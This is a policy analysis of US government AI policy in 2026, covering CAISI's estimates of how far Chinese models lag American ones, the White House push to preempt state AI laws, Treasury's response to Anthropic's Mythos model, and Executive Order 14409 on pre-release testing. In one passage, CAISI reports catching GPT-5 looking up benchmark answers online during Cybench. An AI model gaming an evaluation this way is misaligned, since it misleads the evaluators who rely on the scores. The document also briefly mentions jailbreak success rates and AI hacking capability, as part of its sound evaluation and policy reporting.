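A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. The V4 estimate drew on 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

CAISI then reports ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times V4's (10^(460/400)). On a task that V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time, and Opus 4.6, which scored 199 points above V4, would succeed about 76% of the time.

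CAISI converts a gap in points into months by finding when an American model first reached the Chinese model's level. V4's results were similar to those of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

The statistical error in this estimate is small. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the American frontier rose roughly 460 points in eight months, or 57 points a month. At that rate, the margin of error on V4's score, 28 points either way, equals about two weeks.

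The choice of tests matters far more. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 looked about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. In CAISI's results, V4 was 33 to 39 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on hacking, PortBench and the abstract puzzles, and at most seven points behind on the other six tests. CAISI gives each of its five subject areas equal weight, and hacking and abstract reasoning had only one test each, so the three tests on which V4 did badly carry half the total weight.

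There is a good case for giving heavy weight to the tests on which V4 did poorly. Several models score above 95% on the mathematics tests, so those tests barely distinguish between them. CAISI also says it committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, rather than picking ones that made V4 look weak. Still, the "eight months" figure averages near-parity in mathematics with a much longer lag in other skills.

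### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, July 2026

The next estimate was shorter, at six months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, matched GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, in overall ability. However, the 15 benchmarks behind this estimate do not include ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests on which V4 did worst, so the two figures do not show that China narrowed the gap by two months.

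CAISI calculated a separate gap for hacking, where GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, an American model only four months older. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar gap in its own tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The longer figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

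UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and published preliminary results on 23 July, a week after the model's release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on a test of writing attacks on browser software, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI's earlier report gave GLM-5.2 21.4% on the same benchmark, so scores can vary slightly between runs. K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious kind of attack, while the best American models did so on about half of the 41 tasks.

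In one of ten attempts, K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that nobody was defending. The institutes estimate that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

These results were soon out of date. On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes Chinese open-weight models as catching up with the leading American models in this area.

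### Criticisms of the tests

One complaint is about which American models CAISI chose for comparison. In the 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's V3.1 lost to GPT-5 on every benchmark but beat gpt-oss, an American model that, like V3.1, was free to download, on six of the eight benchmarks in the first table. A company that wants to run a model on its own machines would care more about the comparison with gpt-oss. CAISI's defence is that it aimed to measure how far DeepSeek was from the frontier, and it did publish the gpt-oss scores.

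The choice of comparison model matters even more for cost. For the V4 comparison, CAISI excluded American models that were significantly weaker on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. Excluding expensive models makes a close result likely. AISI compared V4 with Opus 4.5, which has similar hacking skills, and found that tasks both models solved reliably cost $12.50 each with Opus and $0.28 with V4. CAISI's comparison suits a buyer looking for the cheapest adequate model, while AISI's suits someone estimating how much cheaper hacking has become.

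Critics can also object that most people use DeepSeek through its app rather than running the weights themselves, and the app may behave differently. For this reason, China Media Project's *DeepSeeking Truth* (2025) tested R1 for propaganda on its own computers, on an American company's servers and in the Chinese-hosted app. CAISI acknowledges in its GLM-5.2 report that tests of hosted services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

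The safeguard comparison is also uneven because, in the GLM-5.2 report, the American models had their developers' extra filters switched on, while the Chinese models had only the safeguards in their weights. CAISI says this is how a customer would get each model. Running the weights also lets testers know exactly which version they have, whereas a company can change a hosted service at any time. But testers cannot learn this way what DeepSeek does with the data its app collects. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the open-model developer Eric Hartford complains that the 2025 report was framed as a security scare although it contained no evidence of backdoors, malicious code or data theft.

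The most serious criticism is that CAISI is not a neutral judge. Under the AI Action Plan, as reproduced by AGORA, CAISI was to assess "the state of international AI competition", and its parent department promotes American technology. When the DeepSeek results came out, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* noted that the tests had left out DeepSeek's new V3.2.

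CAISI's numbers deserve more trust than the political statements issued with them. The best evidence is that the later reports include results that do not suit Lutnick's message. CAISI found that V4 was cheaper than its American rival on most tests, and that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2. On Cybench, CAISI staff caught GPT-5 looking up answers online in three cases, and NIST published this and noted that no DeepSeek model had done so. AISI's similar estimate for GLM-5.2 is further evidence that CAISI's numbers are sound, at least on hacking.

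### What needed a government laboratory

Outside groups could have done much of this work, and some did it first. Seven of the nine benchmarks for V4 were public, and anyone who could rent enough chips could have run them. By February 2025, researchers had reported a 100% success rate in jailbreaking DeepSeek (Dyos, 2025, *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*), almost eight months before CAISI published its own figure. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) tracked censorship from one DeepSeek version to the next and found that V3 gave complete answers to 52% of sensitive questions in Chinese, and the original R1 to only 30%. The analyst Tim Fist told Congress that DeepSeek was about eight months behind, well before CAISI estimated the gap.

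Even secret tests can come from outside government, as ARC-AGI-2 does. A private group could also build a test like PortBench, as long as developers never saw the questions and customers trusted it to be fair.

CAISI's position helped it most in testing the American models. CAISI tested Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview with the developers' outer safeguards turned off, which an outside laboratory could have done only with each company's consent. With those safeguards on, refusals could have made the American models look worse at hacking than they were, and the gap with China look smaller.

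Government staff also had an advantage on the most sensitive subjects, because CAISI built some of its private benchmarks with other federal agencies and has its own set of questions about dangerous biology. GLM-5.2 answered more of these questions than the American models did, and in more detail. CAISI graded only whether a model answered and how detailed the answer was. Checking whether the answers were correct would take biologists with the right expertise, and possibly a secure laboratory.

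## The National Economic Council and the effort to override state AI laws

CAISI can only ask American developers to cooperate, but states can pass laws that AI companies must obey. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large AI companies to publish their own safety frameworks and comply with them, as Lawfare explains. The Trump administration wants Congress to replace most such laws with one lighter national standard. The president's technology and economic advisers led this effort, with little involvement from the security offices.

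Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides conflicting state laws, and an agency rule made under a statute can do the same. A president cannot override a state law by order alone. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip preemption of state AI laws from Trump's main tax and spending bill, and a second attempt, in the annual defence bill, also failed, according to the National Law Review (2026). On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing federal agencies to act against state AI laws until Congress passed a national standard.

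### What the order told each office to do

The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), divides the work as follows:

| Official | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 |
| Commerce Secretary | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws and refer some to the task force | 11 March 2026 |
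| Commerce Secretary, through the department's communications chief | Make states with listed laws ineligible for some federal broadband money | 11 March 2026 |
| All agencies | Consider giving discretionary grants only to states that do not pass such laws or agree not to enforce them | None |
| Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones | 90 days after Commerce's list |
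| Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state AI laws | 11 March 2026 |
| David Sacks (AI and crypto adviser) and Michael Kratsios (science adviser) | Draft a bill that preempts conflicting state laws | None |
| NEC director | Advise the task force and Commerce on which state laws to target | None |

The order refers to the NEC director only by the formal title "Assistant to the President for Economic Policy", and only as someone to consult. Sacks, Kratsios and the White House counsel were also to be consulted. The order gives no role to the National Cyber Director, the NSA or CISA.

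The order barred Sacks and Kratsios from proposing a bill that would override state laws on child safety, state laws on the state's own use of AI, or most state rules on data centres. These exemptions apply only to the bill, so the order itself does not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

The FTC's task rests on an unusual legal theory. Trump wrote that Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force AI models to give false answers to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. Federal law prohibits companies from deceiving consumers. If a state law required deception, a company could not obey both laws, and the federal law would prevail. The theory works only if courts accept that adjusting a model to avoid discrimination amounts to deceiving its users.

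### How the NEC gained influence

Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the order's main champion. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) reports that the order followed months of lobbying by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and by AI companies led by OpenAI and Google. Sacks kept hundreds of technology investments while in government, and Michigan Public (2025) reported that critics saw his ethics paperwork as giving him "carte blanche" to shape policy.

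The NEC's role grew as other advisers left. Sacks's 130-day term as a special government employee ended in March 2026, and he became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, according to Digital Health Insights. Axios reported in June that Sriram Krishnan, whom it describes as the other key architect of the administration's AI agenda, planned to leave by the end of that month.

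Ryan Baasch, who Axios reports worked with Sacks and Krishnan to push preemption in Congress, stayed on. In January 2026 the White House withdrew his nomination to the FTC and made him an NEC deputy director for technology, telecoms and competition, Mason reported for Reuters. He had previously supervised civil lawsuits brought by the Texas attorney general's office, according to his Federalist Society biography.

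The NEC cannot regulate, but a preemption bill needs its coordination because Commerce cannot decide for Justice or the FTC. For example, if Commerce wanted to list a state law that Justice expected to lose a case over, White House staff would have to broker an agreement or take the dispute to Trump. They also draft proposals and can tell members of Congress what the president is likely to sign.

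The NEC has not always managed to settle such disputes. In late June, Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that White House factions disagreed about how many state laws to preempt.

Since October the NEC has shared coordination with Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force. According to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026), Clayton, the intelligence director, now also leads discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, areas that make up much of the NEC's usual work. Scott Kupor, the task force's co-chair, suggested that it might recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*). The task force has 120 days to do its work.

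### Lawsuits, lists and money

The administration's clearest success came in Colorado. Elon Musk's xAI sued over the state's AI law, and two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case against the state. That same day Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement, and three days later the court blocked it, according to Jung (2026), *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*.

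On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The courts had not ruled on the suits by then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), so they did not establish that the original law was invalid. Colorado had amended the law before, and the lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the change.

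Commerce's list seems to have affected state politics before it existed. A few days before the March deadline, Republican legislators in several states were hesitating over AI safety bills for fear of angering the White House, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's review of the main federal actions, published on 29 November, does not mention a finished list. The broadband penalty applies only to states with listed laws, and the FCC's deadline starts only when Commerce publishes the list.

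The FTC missed its March deadline. On 1 July it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement, under which federal law would override a state law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. In a policy statement, an agency tells companies how it interprets the law, but courts do not have to agree.

White House officials also lobbied Republican state lawmakers directly and sent Utah officials a letter opposing a Republican bill on AI transparency and child safety. Some sources in Axios' *White House leans on GOP states over AI rules* (2026) called this inappropriate, and one Republican legislator complained of "unelected bureaucrats weighing in on issues they shouldn't be".

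Despite the pressure, states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The law firm Lathrop GPM (2026) advised clients that state laws remain enforceable until a court rules or Congress acts.

### The search for a bill

The administration published its legislative recommendations on 20 March 2026. Under the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), states could not:

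- regulate how companies develop AI;
- unduly burden people who use AI for something that would be legal without it;
- penalise developers when someone else breaks the law with their models.

States could still enforce general laws against fraud, protect consumers and children, decide where data centres go and set rules for their own use of AI. The White House also asked Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules. Existing regulators would handle AI in their own industries.

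In June the White House tried to win votes for preemption by offering child-safety laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose support the White House had previously lacked, led the negotiations, according to Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026). The package would have combined preemption with the Kids Online Safety Act, protection against unauthorised digital replicas of people, and age checks. The Next Web's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* reported that the package would block state AI regulation for three years, although Blackburn's office said it would not override every state AI law.

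On 8 June, Baasch, Kratsios and staff from the offices of Susie Wiles and Melania Trump met four child-safety groups. Politico's *White House's new push to block state AI laws* (2026) attributes this list of officials to five unnamed people, but one participant, Jon Schweppe of the conservative American Principles Project, described the meeting on the record. He said the White House wanted a package that could get the 60 votes most bills need in the Senate. The groups asked for rules on children's use of chatbots and a narrower override of state law. An unnamed White House official told Politico that nothing was agreed.

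Technology companies were also a difficult constituency. They all wanted preemption, but Meta supported a bill requiring app stores to verify users' ages, while Apple and Google opposed it.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had meanwhile released a draft that would preempt state laws for three years. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

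Their FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still protect children and regulate businesses that use AI. But on 19 November, Trahan called for "floor preemption" in a published summary, which would make the federal rules a minimum and let stricter state laws stand. Companies would then still face the differing state rules that the White House set out to end.

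No preemption bill had become law by early December 2026. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) notes that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. That gives Trahan more leverage, although Trump can veto what Congress passes.

### The case for national rules and the case against

Supporters see state AI laws chiefly as a barrier to growth. Trump argued in the December order that fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, and that some states regulate conduct beyond their borders. The March framework adds that AI development is "inherently interstate" and affects foreign policy and national security. Sacks said the US leads China by only six to nine months and warned that it could lose that lead through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

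Sacks's figure is close to CAISI's estimates, but a narrow lead does not show that state laws are slowing American companies. Neither the order nor the framework estimates what those laws cost. The argument about start-ups is stronger against rules that cover every business using AI than against a law like California's, which applies only to large developers.

Opponents object that the administration would remove protections before Congress has replaced them. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, said that states "must be allowed to act in the public interest in the meantime", according to Insurance Journal (2025), and planned a bill to repeal the order. Some of Trump's allies were also hostile, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, who called preemption "AI Amnesty" and accused Sacks of misleading the president, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI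 laws* (2025).

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), predicted that the order would "hit a brick wall in the courts". He disputed the claim that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. Courts sometimes strike down state laws that burden trade between states even when Congress has not acted, but Carson considers the administration's version of this argument flimsy and far too broad.

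EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right, and the order instead relies on lawsuits, grant conditions and a request to Congress. But Colorado stopped enforcing its law without losing on the merits, so the administration can sometimes get much of what it wants without a ruling.

### Hassett's drug-approval idea

On 6 May 2026, NEC director Kevin Hassett suggested something much stricter than a light national standard. He said the White House was studying a possible executive order under which models like Anthropic's Mythos would be released only after being "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

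The Food and Drug Administration can keep a new drug off the market until its maker shows it is safe and effective. An equivalent system for AI would let the government block a finished model. The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026) named CAISI as a possible reviewer, although only Congress could have given it the power to refuse approval.

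The technology industry and other parts of the White House resisted the idea, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) recounts that Wiles reportedly played down Hassett's comments inside the administration, and that Sacks argued publicly for strengthening American computer systems rather than constraining American companies. Even after officials rewrote the draft order to forbid mandatory licensing, Sacks worried that voluntary reviews might become compulsory.

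Trump postponed the signing planned for 21 May. The order he signed on 2 June kept the ban on mandatory licensing, and Sacks cited it that day to reassure people who feared an "FDA for AI", according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026).

Hassett's remark was tentative and did not commit the NEC to a policy. It was compatible with preemption in principle, since Congress could license AI models nationally and forbid states to add their own rules. The Daily Signal reported that orders on AI safety might help win votes for the administration's national framework. But drug-style approval would be far from the "minimally burdensome" standard that Trump had set in December and that Baasch was still trying to get through Congress in June.

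## How Claude Mythos brought Treasury into AI security

Hassett's drug-approval idea was one of several reactions to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The model could find and exploit security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Defense One (2026) reported that it had already found thousands of serious flaws. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their software first. Anthropic warned that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate", according to Fortune (2026).

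Horizon notes that Treasury had very little involvement in AI policy until then. Within two months it had a leading role in the government's response, and its secretary was in a dispute with the National Cyber Director over who should do what.

### April and May 2026

Before Anthropic announced Mythos, a White House briefing on the model worried Vice President JD Vance, who had until then championed deregulating AI, according to TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*. About a week before the announcement, Vance and Bessent held a call with the heads of Anthropic, Alphabet, OpenAI, Microsoft and two security companies, and questioned them about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which relies on a CNBC report.

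On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called bank chiefs to Treasury's headquarters at short notice. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) lists the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those summoned. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend. Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risk and were protecting their systems. The details come from unnamed sources, but Hassett confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

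Hassett also said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". No law required Anthropic to wait, though his wording made the restriction sound like a government decision.

By mid-April, CISA and parts of the intelligence community were testing Mythos, and Treasury wanted access too, according to Axios. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon stood in the way. The company had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Trump told every agency to stop using its products. That instruction was on hold while the two sides fought in court.

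On 17 April Wiles and Bessent met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the White House. A source told Axios that both sides tried to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from the company's dealings with other departments. The White House called the meeting "productive and constructive". When reporters asked Trump about it, he said "I have no idea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026). One unnamed administration official complained to Axios that Anthropic was using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government".

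Ten days later, Treasury brought together banks, insurers, technology firms and regulators to discuss AI and cybersecurity (U.S. Treasury, *READOUT*, 2026).

Meanwhile, officials were drafting an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Trump postponed the signing on 21 May, telling reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, Fortune (2026) reported. Neither Bessent nor Cairncross had advance notice, according to Frazier.

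### Why a finance ministry had a claim

Treasury had a formal claim to a part in AI policy because it was the lead agency for financial services. Bessent sought a larger one after banks warned that advanced models could threaten critical infrastructure, including the Federal Reserve's payment systems, according to unnamed people quoted in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026).

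The most important of these systems is Fedwire, which banks use to send each other money instantly. In the first quarter of 2026 it carried more than 54 million transfers worth over $283 trillion, averaging about $5 million each. Treasury uses Fedwire for its own payments. Private alternatives could not handle all the traffic, so a long outage could damage the whole economy. Banks had worked with Treasury and the Fed on backup arrangements for years before Mythos.

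Regulators classify all the banks at the April meeting as systemically important, meaning that the failure of one could endanger the wider financial system. Some of Bloomberg's sources said Powell's presence showed that the concern was this risk, not the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

Bessent, who used to run a hedge fund, also had the bankers' trust. A source told Axios that companies and infrastructure operators saw him as "a sober actor". Two officials and two industry representatives told POLITICO that Dimon went to him with worries about how slowly the government was responding (*National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross is leading the effort*, 2026).

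But the flaws Mythos found were in software that almost everyone uses. None of Anthropic's published examples was specific to a financial institution, Bloomberg noted, although one browser flaw could have let a hacker's website read data from a victim's bank. Hospitals and water companies use the same browsers, and Treasury is not their lead agency. CISA is supposed to coordinate across sectors.

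Bessent could point out that Treasury has to care about electricity and telephone lines because banks need them, but the Energy Department could use the same reasoning to claim a say over banks. Treasury's lead-agency role also gave it no power over Anthropic. In mid-April, Treasury was still asking to use Mythos while warning banks about it.

### Treasury's AI offices

Horizon wrote in June that little was public about which Treasury offices would handle the new work or what capacity they had, but it named three likely candidates.

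Treasury's AI Transformation Office, set up in 2025, coordinates the department's own use of AI. Its head, Paras Malik, is Treasury's chief AI officer and a counsellor to Bessent. *U.S. Department of the Treasury’s AI Strategy for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Malik, 2025) is about using AI to improve Treasury's operations.

The office also worked with the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of regulators that Bessent chairs, to run the series of meetings that included the April discussion. Treasury had announced the series mainly as a way to help financial firms find good uses for AI and adopt it safely. Christina Skinner, the Treasury official responsible for the council, argued that a financial system is less secure if its firms cannot use AI to detect fraud. Treasury was therefore encouraging banks to adopt AI more widely as well as warning them about it.

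The Office of Cybersecurity and Critical Infrastructure Protection, which does Treasury's lead-agency work, is closer to the problem and has coordinated an internal group of senior officials on AI. The third candidate, the office of Chief Information Officer Sam Corcos, runs Treasury's computer systems and could build the technical side of the software-flaw clearinghouse that Trump assigned to Treasury in June.

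These Treasury offices know about banks, incident response and government computing, but testing a frontier model or checking thousands of reported software flaws takes other skills. CSIS points out that much of the government's cyber expertise is in ONCD and the departments of War and Homeland Security. Treasury could borrow or hire experts, but Bessent's influence had grown faster than his department's known technical staff.

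### What ONCD was already doing

ONCD had started work on AI security before Mythos appeared. In February 2026 Cairncross announced that the office was writing an AI security policy framework "hand-in-glove" with OSTP. He gave no completion date, according to Washington Technology's *White House cyber shop is crafting AI security policy framework*.

Cairncross compared AI with the early internet, whose designers optimised it for commerce and communication and left others to add security later. He wanted American AI systems to have security built in from the start. At another event, he said security should help companies expand AI faster and not be "seen as a barrier", Cybersecurity Dive reported.

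Cairncross described the framework as a way to protect AI systems, for example from attackers who corrupt their training data. Mythos raised the opposite problem because it could attack other software. A well-protected model can still be a dangerous hacking tool, so the framework would not have helped a bank much in April even if ONCD had finished it.

ONCD had also produced a few-page national cyber strategy, which the White House released in March. After the Mythos announcement, Cairncross held many calls and meetings with company executives, security experts and other officials. He also led the drafting of the executive order, according to POLITICO.

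### Bessent and Cairncross

Almost everything known about the dispute between Bessent and Cairncross comes from unnamed people. Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly on the risks to critical infrastructure and the financial system, and they disagreed about how their responsibilities were divided. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) attributes this account to several people, including a senior White House official.

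Axios reported in June that the clash had deepened and that Cairncross thought Treasury had become too involved. His side has had much less coverage. ONCD did not respond to POLITICO or Axios, and most of the sources who gave details were critical of him.

Four officials and five industry representatives told POLITICO in May that Cairncross lacked urgency or expertise. Before some meetings, his office had sent companies a list of questions, including "What is the most effective role for the government?" At some meetings he gave a short introduction and left his chief of staff, Lara Smith, in charge. Neither had a background in cyber policy. Cairncross had been a senior official at the Republican National Committee and had run a federal foreign aid agency.

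Bessent's allies found Cairncross too slow, but three officials told POLITICO that his office had tried to rush the order through before other agencies were comfortable with it. Agencies considered parts of the first draft impractical for legal or privacy reasons, and they objected so strongly that the drafters effectively started again. Both complaints could be fair, since having to rewrite a rushed draft also causes delay.

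White House spokesperson Liz Huston said in May that Cairncross was "doing excellent work", and in June that he and Bessent were working closely together. A spokesperson would probably say this whether or not they were getting on. Two news organisations, citing sources inside the government, reported the disagreement, so it was probably real, but there is less reason to trust the sources on who was to blame.

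ONCD was also short of people. POLITICO's sources said it had roughly three dozen staff, down from nearly 100 under Biden, and only a few worked on policy. A White House official said the smaller staff was more efficient. Cuts at CISA and the National Security Council had left fewer people elsewhere to share the work. ONCD then lost some of its few AI specialists. Thomas Lind, Cairncross's head of policy, left in June and joined OpenAI in October, according to Axios.

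### Was ONCD doing its job?

On 2 June, Kevin Frazier argued in Lawfare that ONCD might not be doing the coordinating job Congress created it to do. He noted that Bessent was reportedly the one pushing for stronger action on AI. Cairncross was reportedly hesitant about the order, which was hard to explain because he had told the Senate during his confirmation that he wanted a "robust information exchange" between government and companies. Trump had then pulled the order without warning either of them. Frazier thought these events suggested that nobody was reliably coordinating the response, partly because of the office's weak legal powers.

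There is good evidence, however, that ONCD was central to the work. Horizon also reports that ONCD led much of the drafting of the June order. The version Trump postponed in May would have given ONCD 60 days to write a cybersecurity framework. According to sources in The Daily Signal's *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*, it would also have told Cairncross to design a voluntary arrangement for AI developers to work with the government on releasing new models. More than 30 House members from both parties wrote to Cairncross in May asking for action on AI-powered threats, so they evidently saw this as his responsibility. Frazier himself mentions reports that Cairncross would lead the next steps after the postponement.

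Frazier's timing was also unlucky. His article describes the order as "on the back burner", and Trump signed it the same day.

This evidence rebuts the charge that ONCD was absent, but it doesn't show that the office coordinated well. A coordinator should find out what other agencies will accept before a draft is nearly finished, and by POLITICO's account ONCD failed to do that the first time. Trump's late change of mind is weaker evidence against Cairncross, because a coordinator can't stop a president from listening to someone else.

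The final order gave ONCD mostly consulting roles, while Treasury got the clearinghouse and a share of the work on model testing. CSIS questioned whether the right offices were in charge. But Congress set up ONCD to advise and coordinate, so the order alone does not prove that the office had failed.

Frazier's explanation for the office's troubles is only partly convincing. He cites Costello and Montgomery's point that a director's influence depends on closeness to the president, but Cairncross had that advantage. A former national security official told POLITICO that top cyber priorities went through ONCD "because Susie Wiles trusts Sean so much". Cairncross's two Senate-confirmed predecessors had spent decades in intelligence work but sometimes struggled for influence because Biden relied on his National Security Council's cyber staff.

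Cairncross lacked technical staff and a draft that other agencies could accept. Frazier's proposal to pay for more experts would help with both. His other main proposal, a law giving the director "primary responsibility" for cyber strategy, might have given Cairncross a better argument against Treasury's growing role, but it would not have improved the first draft.

### The end of the rivalry

FedScoop (2026) reported that Bessent defended the order before a Senate committee the day after Trump signed it, and later that month he called himself "one of the point people on our AI policy". Cairncross also remained involved, holding technical meetings with Anthropic over the summer and presenting the administration's plans in August in CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI*.

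In September Bessent was a frontrunner to become Trump's "AI czar", according to three unnamed sources cited in *Bessent eyed for Trump’s ‘AI czar’* (Gold and Talcott, 2026). Trump chose Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, instead.

Cairncross left in November. Two sources told Axios that he did not want to serve another two years and left early so the Senate could confirm a successor before Democrats took control in January. But *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (Matishak, 2026) says that Trump's aide Stephen Miller reportedly pushed to remove Cairncross for lacking the credentials.

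Trump plans to nominate Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer and a former head of security at the consumer goods company Unilever, as National Cyber Director. Clayton is acting director and intends to stay until the Senate confirms Davies, according to *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026).

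## Executive Order 14409 and the pre-release testing framework

Treasury's role in AI security comes from Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in private on 2 June 2026. Section 2 directs agencies to strengthen the country's computer systems and sets up a clearinghouse for software flaws. Section 3 creates a voluntary process for the government to examine AI models before release. It applies to any "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking ability passes a threshold set by a classified test.

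### Who acts, who advises and who decides

This table follows the text of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

| Clause | Task | Who acts | Whom they consult | Deadline (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | Defend classified and military networks | Committee on National Security Systems | – | 2 July |
| 2(b) | Defend the Department of War's own systems | Secretary of War | – | 2 July |
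| 2(c) | Issue binding security directives to civilian agencies; help agencies, states and infrastructure operators get security tools | Homeland Security, through CISA | Office of Management and Budget (OMB), national security adviser, National Cyber Director | 2 July |
| 2(d) | Form the clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | National Cyber Director, NSA, CISA | 2 July |
| 2(e) | Look for grant money for AI that detects software flaws | OMB | National Cyber Director, CISA | 2 July |
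| 2(f) | Expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | – | 1 August |
| 3(a) | Build the classified test of hacking ability | Treasury, NSA, CISA | White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), science adviser, Commerce (through NIST) | 1 August |
| 3(a) | Decide which models are covered | NSA director | National Cyber Director, science adviser, CISA, others in the Department of War | None |
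| 3(b) | Design the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA, CISA | Same as for the test | 1 August |
| 4 | Give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | Attorney General | – | None |

The most important decision in section 3 is which models are covered. The NSA director makes that decision and does not have to consult Treasury or NIST. Treasury helps build the test, so Bessent can influence how the government measures a model, but he has no formal say in the result.

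The sentence in the order that gives the director "such a determination" follows a phrase about setting the threshold, so it could mean that the director sets the threshold and somebody else applies it to each model. Horizon takes it to mean that the director decides model by model, which is the more natural reading because the order names nobody else to do it.

Clause 2(d) is also ambiguous about NSA's role. BGR, a lobbying firm, describes Treasury, NSA and CISA as setting up the clearinghouse together, while Horizon treats NSA as an adviser to Treasury.

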